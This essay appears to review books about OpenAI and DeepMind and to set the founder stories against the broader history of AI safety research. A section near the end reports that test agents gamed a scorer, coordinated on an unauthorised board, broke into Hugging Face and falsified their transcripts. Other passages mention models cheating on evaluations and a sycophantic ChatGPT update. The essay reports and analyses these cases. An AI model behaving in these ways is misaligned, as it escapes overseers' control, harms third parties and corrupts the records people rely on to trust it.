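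The firing was about AI safety mainly because of the purpose of OpenAI's board, since an ordinary company's board might have dismissed a chief executive for the same behaviour. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that people close to Altman doubted him both as the head of a company and as a leader of AI development, and the second doubt would have been unusual at a company such as Quora.

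It is less clear that keeping Altman out would have made anyone safer. If the directors had refused to give in, most of OpenAI's researchers might have gone to Microsoft, which had no charter obliging it to put humanity first, leaving the nonprofit in control of an almost empty laboratory. Some employees were probably bluffing about leaving, and Microsoft might have found it hard to absorb so many people, so the threat may have been weaker than it looked. But the directors could not test it without risking the organization they governed.

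The board might have done better to use smaller powers than dismissal. It could, for example, have required the joint safety board to report to it directly, or required its own written approval for each major release. Employees probably would not have revolted over a delayed product, and a chief executive who evaded a written rule would have left evidence the directors could show others. These measures would have required Altman's cooperation, which the directors had stopped expecting. But because they tried to remove him without a full inquiry, they had no findings to publish when the staff asked what he had done.

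### The film

The firing is the climax of Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial*. Simon Rich wrote the original script, and Andrew Garfield plays Altman, with Yura Borisov as Sutskever and Ike Barinholtz as Musk. Amazon MGM Studios approved the film but dropped it in June 2026, several months after its parent company closed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, according to Screen Daily. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the investment was the reason. Several distributors passed before Neon bought the film, and after reshoots it became "markedly darker" than the original script, Dark Horizons' *First Trailer* reports. It premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October. Neon plans a wider release in January, after the limited one on Christmas Day.

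Most of the early reviews of *Artificial* are favourable. mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026) sums up the festival's response in its headline, while ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) is less favourable. Critics differ over what kind of film it is. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, calls Garfield "diabolical", while Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, finds the film sometimes quite funny and doesn't think it indicts the people building AI.

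Cheshire describes a story that begins in 2003 with a gifted-child scene, in which the seventeen-year-old Sutskever walks into Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto. Sutskever is the upright, idealistic hero, and Altman is "a gifted leader and a quasi-sociopath". Sutskever looks less heroic in the deposition, which shows that he waited a year for the votes, passed along accusations he hadn't checked and changed sides within three days. He may still have been right about Altman, but an audience that has watched an honest man confront a dishonest one will have little reason to ask what evidence he had.

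Cheshire thinks the film makes a strong case that personality and ego shape how AI enters the world. The firing is a good test of that view because the directors removed the personality. Within three days, if Altman did not return to OpenAI, he was likely to run a similar laboratory inside Microsoft, with many of the same researchers and the same computers. *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* (Ryan, 2026) compares Garfield's Altman to the crooked stockbroker in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, but with humanity's future in his charge. The stockbroker's firm closed once the authorities caught up with him. OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman, but it could not stop Microsoft from hiring him.

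## What these books leave out of the history of AI safety

A 400-page history has room for people who never ran a company, even if a two-hour film about OpenAI needs a hero. Whom the history should include depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Others, like Lanchester, reserve the term for harm that is still hypothetical. A study of racial bias in face recognition counts as AI safety only under the first definition.

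Under either definition, researchers rather than chief executives do most of the work. Some train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Others study interpretability, or how a neural network arrives at an answer, or test whether a model could help somebody attack a computer system. The testers may work for a lab, for an independent organisation such as the nonprofit METR or, since 2023, for a government. The fear of losing control of machines is also much older than the labs. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer.

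### What the chapter titles show

Nobody has published a count of the pages these books give to each subject, so their tables of contents are a rough substitute. Library catalogues reproduce four of the six. ECU Libraries lists the chapters of *Empire of AI* and *The Infinity Machine*, and Arlington Heights Memorial Library lists those of *The Optimist* and *Genius Makers*.

| Book | Chapters | Titles about founders and fights, for example | Chapters that touch on safety, for example |
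|---|---|---|---|
| *Genius Makers* | 21 | "Ambition", "Rivalry" | "Bigotry", "Weaponization" |
| *The Optimist* | 17 | "Sam Altman for president", "The blip" | "Altruists" |
| *Empire of AI* | 18 | "Divine right", "Cloak-and-dagger" | "Gods and demons", "Disaster capitalism" |
| *The Infinity Machine* | 20 | "Thiel trouble", "Get Google" | "Out of Eden" |

None of the 76 titles mentions training on human feedback, interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, an outside evaluator or a government institute. Hagey's first eight chapters, nearly half of her total, cover the years up to 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded.

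Titles are weak evidence. A chapter called "ChatGPT" may well explain how OpenAI trained it. Metz's "Bigotry" deals with biased image recognition and "Weaponization" with Google's work for the Pentagon, so both are about safety on the broad definition. The books also contain more science than their titles suggest. The economist Shane Greenstein writes in Digitopoly's *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* that Mallaby explains deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in depth without any maths. But those methods are for making AI more capable, and a reader could understand them well without knowing how anyone checks whether a model is safe.

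This account of the other two books relies on their publishers' descriptions. Olson's *Supremacy* focuses on the continuing rivalry between Altman and Hassabis. Roose's book seems to cover more, since NetGalley's description mentions White House officials and AI safety summits, but it associates the summits with "doomers" who battle "accelerationists".

In early November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Hagey's and Hao's books spend whole chapters on the firing, but none of the four books has a chapter on the institutes, which went on to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The Bletchley Park summit, where Britain launched its institute, may have failed to control the AI race, as The Wire suggests, but the institute continued to operate after the summit.

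Outside evaluators are harder to write about because their work has few scenes. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had an AI system read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was doing badly on tests on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that this was unlikely, but the review also found many cases of the model cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions to make sure the test results weren't misleading. The checklist works only if OpenAI answers truthfully, so even an evaluator has a reason to care what Hagey and Hao found out about the company's leaders.

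### Public money and paid labellers

Greenstein's main complaint about Mallaby concerns who paid for the science. In 2009 the National Science Foundation, the American agency that funds research which industry neglects, gave the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars "when no one else would." Li was building ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Three years later Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky used it to show that neural networks could recognise images far better than other methods. Mallaby credits Li's foresight and persistence, but not the grant. Greenstein adds that the British equivalent, UK Research and Innovation, gave Hassabis nothing. (That agency dates from 2018, so he must mean the research councils it replaced.)

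The grant did more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. Leaving it out still affects how readers think about safety, because in a history where only founders and investors take risks, public oversight looks like interference by people who contributed nothing. In 2023 the foundation started a programme of about $20 million to fund safety research directly, partly with money from Open Philanthropy.

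ImageNet also depended on tens of thousands of online workers, who sorted the pictures for small payments. Of the six authors, only Hao makes such people central to her book's argument. She spent time with Oskarina Fuentes, a well-educated Venezuelan who turned to classifying content for the contractor Appen when her country's economy collapsed. Fuentes didn't dislike the work, but she wanted a full-time contract, a steady salary, health care and a manager she could talk to. In an interview with The Intercept (2026), Hao compares AI companies with empires, which also built economic power by exploiting labour.

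Reviewers who disagree with Hao about much else admire her writing about the workers behind AI. The writer and programmer Paul Ford, in Ftrain's *AI’s Hot, Hot Mess*, wanted ten times as much of it, with the Venezuelans and Kenyans in the story from the beginning. Transformer's *Book review* finds her comparisons with slavery distasteful but thinks she is at her best when she writes about the workers. It also notes that she says almost nothing about harm from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The Wire finds the labour practices behind AI "largely absent" from Mallaby's book.

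Hao's reporting on resources needs more caution. In November 2025, after outsiders checked her figures, she acknowledged that the book overstated a Chilean data centre's water use a thousandfold because of a unit conversion error. The mistake weakens one of her main examples of environmental harm but doesn't affect her interviews with workers.

### The people in "human feedback"

Hao presents data work as exploitation, but it is also part of the technical history of AI safety. Kenyan workers, for example, helped OpenAI build filters that protected users from the kind of text the workers had to read. One of the workers, Mophat Okinyi, suffered severe and lasting psychological trauma, according to *"Empire of AI" by Karen Hao*, a summary by Melchor Fernandez on a personal blog.

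Other workers taught the models how to behave, using a technique that goes back to a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei. The researchers showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. A second program, the reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted people's choices, and the robot practised to raise its score. If two clips have scores a and b, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ), so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73 percent chance. After about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, which is hard to define in code.

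OpenAI later used the same method on language models, with contractors ranking written answers instead of clips. Making ChatGPT helpful took more than a thousand contractors around the world, according to Melchor Fernandez's summary of Hao. One was a Kenyan named Winnie, who worked long hours for piece rates she couldn't predict.

This history is hard to fit into a founder story centered on Altman's temperament. Two labs that the books treat as rivals developed the technique together, and several of its inventors cared about it mainly as a way to make AI do what people want. The technique then helped make ChatGPT popular, so safety research contributed to the race that made the labs less cautious.

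### The missing users

Ford writes that the "one big thing missing" from *Empire of AI* is the users. Hundreds of millions of people were using OpenAI's products and changing how they worked, he writes, yet they appear only in the background. Greenstein similarly complains that *The Infinity Machine* explains little about how DeepMind's discoveries got into Google's services. He would have liked a comparison with IBM's Watson, a computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and then lost IBM billions of dollars when the company tried to sell it.

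Users matter to a history of AI safety because they often find faults first and sometimes help cause them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days after users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training that limited flattery. A few of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it.

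Hagey's and Hao's books came out a few weeks later, too soon to include this episode. It would be hard to tell as a story about character anyway, because the company followed ordinary business practice in asking people what they liked and giving them more of it, and nobody had to lie to overrule the testers.

### Safety as Mallaby tells it

Mallaby's book shows that not all founder books ignore safety. The Wire's reviewers praise him for not letting the subject "slide into the background" and say that he returns to it with increasing urgency. Near the end, he quotes Hassabis telling a Davos audience in 2025 that the arrival of AI agents would be "a threshold moment for the systems becoming far more risky".

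But the examples The Wire lists, like DeepMind's long negotiations with Google, are all attempts at oversight. In each case, the leaders of a company or a country tried to bind themselves or each other, which suits a book about leaders. None is a research result that an oversight body could use to work out what to look for. In a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, Mallaby describes his book as "a portrait of a remarkable human" and the story of that person's quest to build remarkable machines. Such a book naturally covers safety when it helps or hinders the quest.

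The LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* calls most of it carefully researched but notes that Mallaby refers to Oxford's Future of Life Institute when he means the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre Nick Bostrom ran there until 2024. The Future of Life Institute is an American organisation that campaigns and gives grants. The names are easy to confuse, but these were two of the most important organisations in the movement that worried about AI before the labs became famous.

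### Communities, papers and jobs

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is a different kind of history, about that movement. It traces how effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something nearly as bad) and AI safety came together as the shared ideas of one community. It then examines four ways the community developed and spread those ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study's method as ethnography, in which researchers observe a group as an anthropologist would. It reports that Ahmed and colleagues found a close-knit group that relied heavily on trust and reputation and had a large influence on policy for its size.

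A history of this kind can explain connections that look like coincidence or conspiracy in a book about one company. Open Philanthropy, where Helen Toner had worked, promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The field was so small that a director interested in AI safety was likely to have links to effective altruism, as Toner did, but readers who know only the boardroom story may see those links as evidence of a plot.

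A history centered on the AI safety community would also be incomplete. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore parallel groups in depth, including those who work on AI's current harms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual community outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. A historian who spends years in that community could come to share its view of who matters, as a biographer may come to share a founder's.

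Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, start from publications instead. Their search of two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, finished on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". They found another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading them, they kept 383 and sorted these by the kind of risk they dealt with. The largest of the eight groups concerned noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the data or blurred pictures. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, the danger that dominates the founder books, and included work on whether a system will let people correct it or switch it off.

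The search probably produced part of that ranking, because engineers usually call a method "robust" if it copes with noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they missed much of what appears on forums, in preprints and in the companies' own reports, where people worried about losing control of AI tend to publish. Their review is good evidence that safety research is broader than the labs' quarrels, but a risk can be serious even if few papers address it, so the review is a poor guide to which risks deserve the most work.

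A third approach is to count jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds up estimated staff at each organisation its author could find. The total for 2022 was 400 full-time workers, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. By 2025 it was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. The whole field grew by about 40 percent a year, technical research by 26 percent and other work by 71 percent.

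| What the history counts or follows | Source | Method | Result | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A community | Ahmed and colleagues | Ethnography | Three shared ideas, four ways of spreading them | Groups that study present harm |
| Papers | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Search of two databases, then references | 383 papers kept out of 2,783 | Most preprints, forum posts and company reports |
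| Jobs | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Staff estimates for each organisation | 400 in 2022, about 1,100 in 2025 | Organisations missing from the list |

A commenter on the forum objected that the list left out dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add some. The estimate covers only work on AGI, so it also excludes most of the people who wrote the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed. Even this low estimate shows how small the labs' dramas were relative to the field, since OpenAI's Superalignment team had only about 25 people left when the company closed it. The rapid growth outside technical research was a large change in the field during the same three years that the founder books spend on ChatGPT and the firing.

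### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No founder planned or took part in the attack, which makes it a good test of what a founder narrative can explain.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

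OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, intending each to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents wanted the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Much of this effort was unnecessary, because the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check.

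Even here, some readers looked for a main character. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, someone asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join in, so that people could honour it. A writer who preferred a villain could choose the agent that did the most to organise the others. While active, it sent about 10 percent of the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be from about 17 to 48 percent. But many agents were working on the same projects before it began handing out tasks, so the attack might have happened without it.

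A writer telling a founder story would more likely begin with Altman and ask whether his haste caused the break-in. Some of the known causes, such as the broken tasks and a shared system that nobody had designed to keep agents apart, have little to do with his personality. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Companies with very different leaders had much the same trouble, as they did in the rush that followed ChatGPT. METR wants investigators to ask how training and working conditions produce such behaviour.

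Wijk and colleagues had a written record of the agents' reasoning as they acted, which historians of human events almost never get. But the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsified passages. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

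Access was a problem too. OpenAI set the scope, could remove any non-public information and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Biographers who need a founder to keep talking face similar pressure and seldom describe it so openly. Another reader on LessWrong wanted OpenAI to grant the access and editorial independence that American investigators have after a plane crash.

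Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the official period was 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not check OpenAI's own 37-page report on the incident.

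Unlike a founder narrative, METR's investigation explains in detail what the agents did, but it does not cover the people at OpenAI who approved the test, should have been watching it or might have warned that something was wrong. Hagey and Hao know how to report on people in those roles. If Altman or his deputies cut the monitoring staff or hurried the test, a reporter with good sources is more likely to find out than an investigator who depends on OpenAI's invitation.

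### Whether a readable book has to leave this out

Readers who want to understand AI safety will find the same few executives in all six books, and may reasonably conclude that these are the people who make AI safe or dangerous. The omissions in any one book are easier to defend, because every readable history omits most of what happened. It would be unfair, for example, to blame Mallaby for not writing about interpretability when he promised a portrait of Hassabis.

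A readable book does not need a founder at its center, either. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* came out in 2020, before any of the six, and also relied on many interviews. It is organized by problem, in three parts called "Prophecy", "Agency" and "Normativity", with chapters on fairness, seeing inside a model and learning what people want. The book is full of people, but each appears because of something they worked on, so the reader meets a new group when the problem changes. Christian had less drama to compete with in 2020, and a publisher might well have asked for more about Altman three years later.

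Older books on dangerous products offer another model. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, Garrison Lovely hopes that his book about AI, *Obsolete*, can do what Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) did for environmentalism and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) did for consumer safety. Carson wrote about pesticides and Nader about car design, and both products were already doing harm. A writer on future AI doesn't have that advantage, but some harms and failures have already happened. Agents have broken out of a test, building filters has traumatised workers, and a chatbot has flattered its users. Nader's first chapter is about a Chevrolet with a dangerous rear suspension. His book became a bestseller, partly because General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing.
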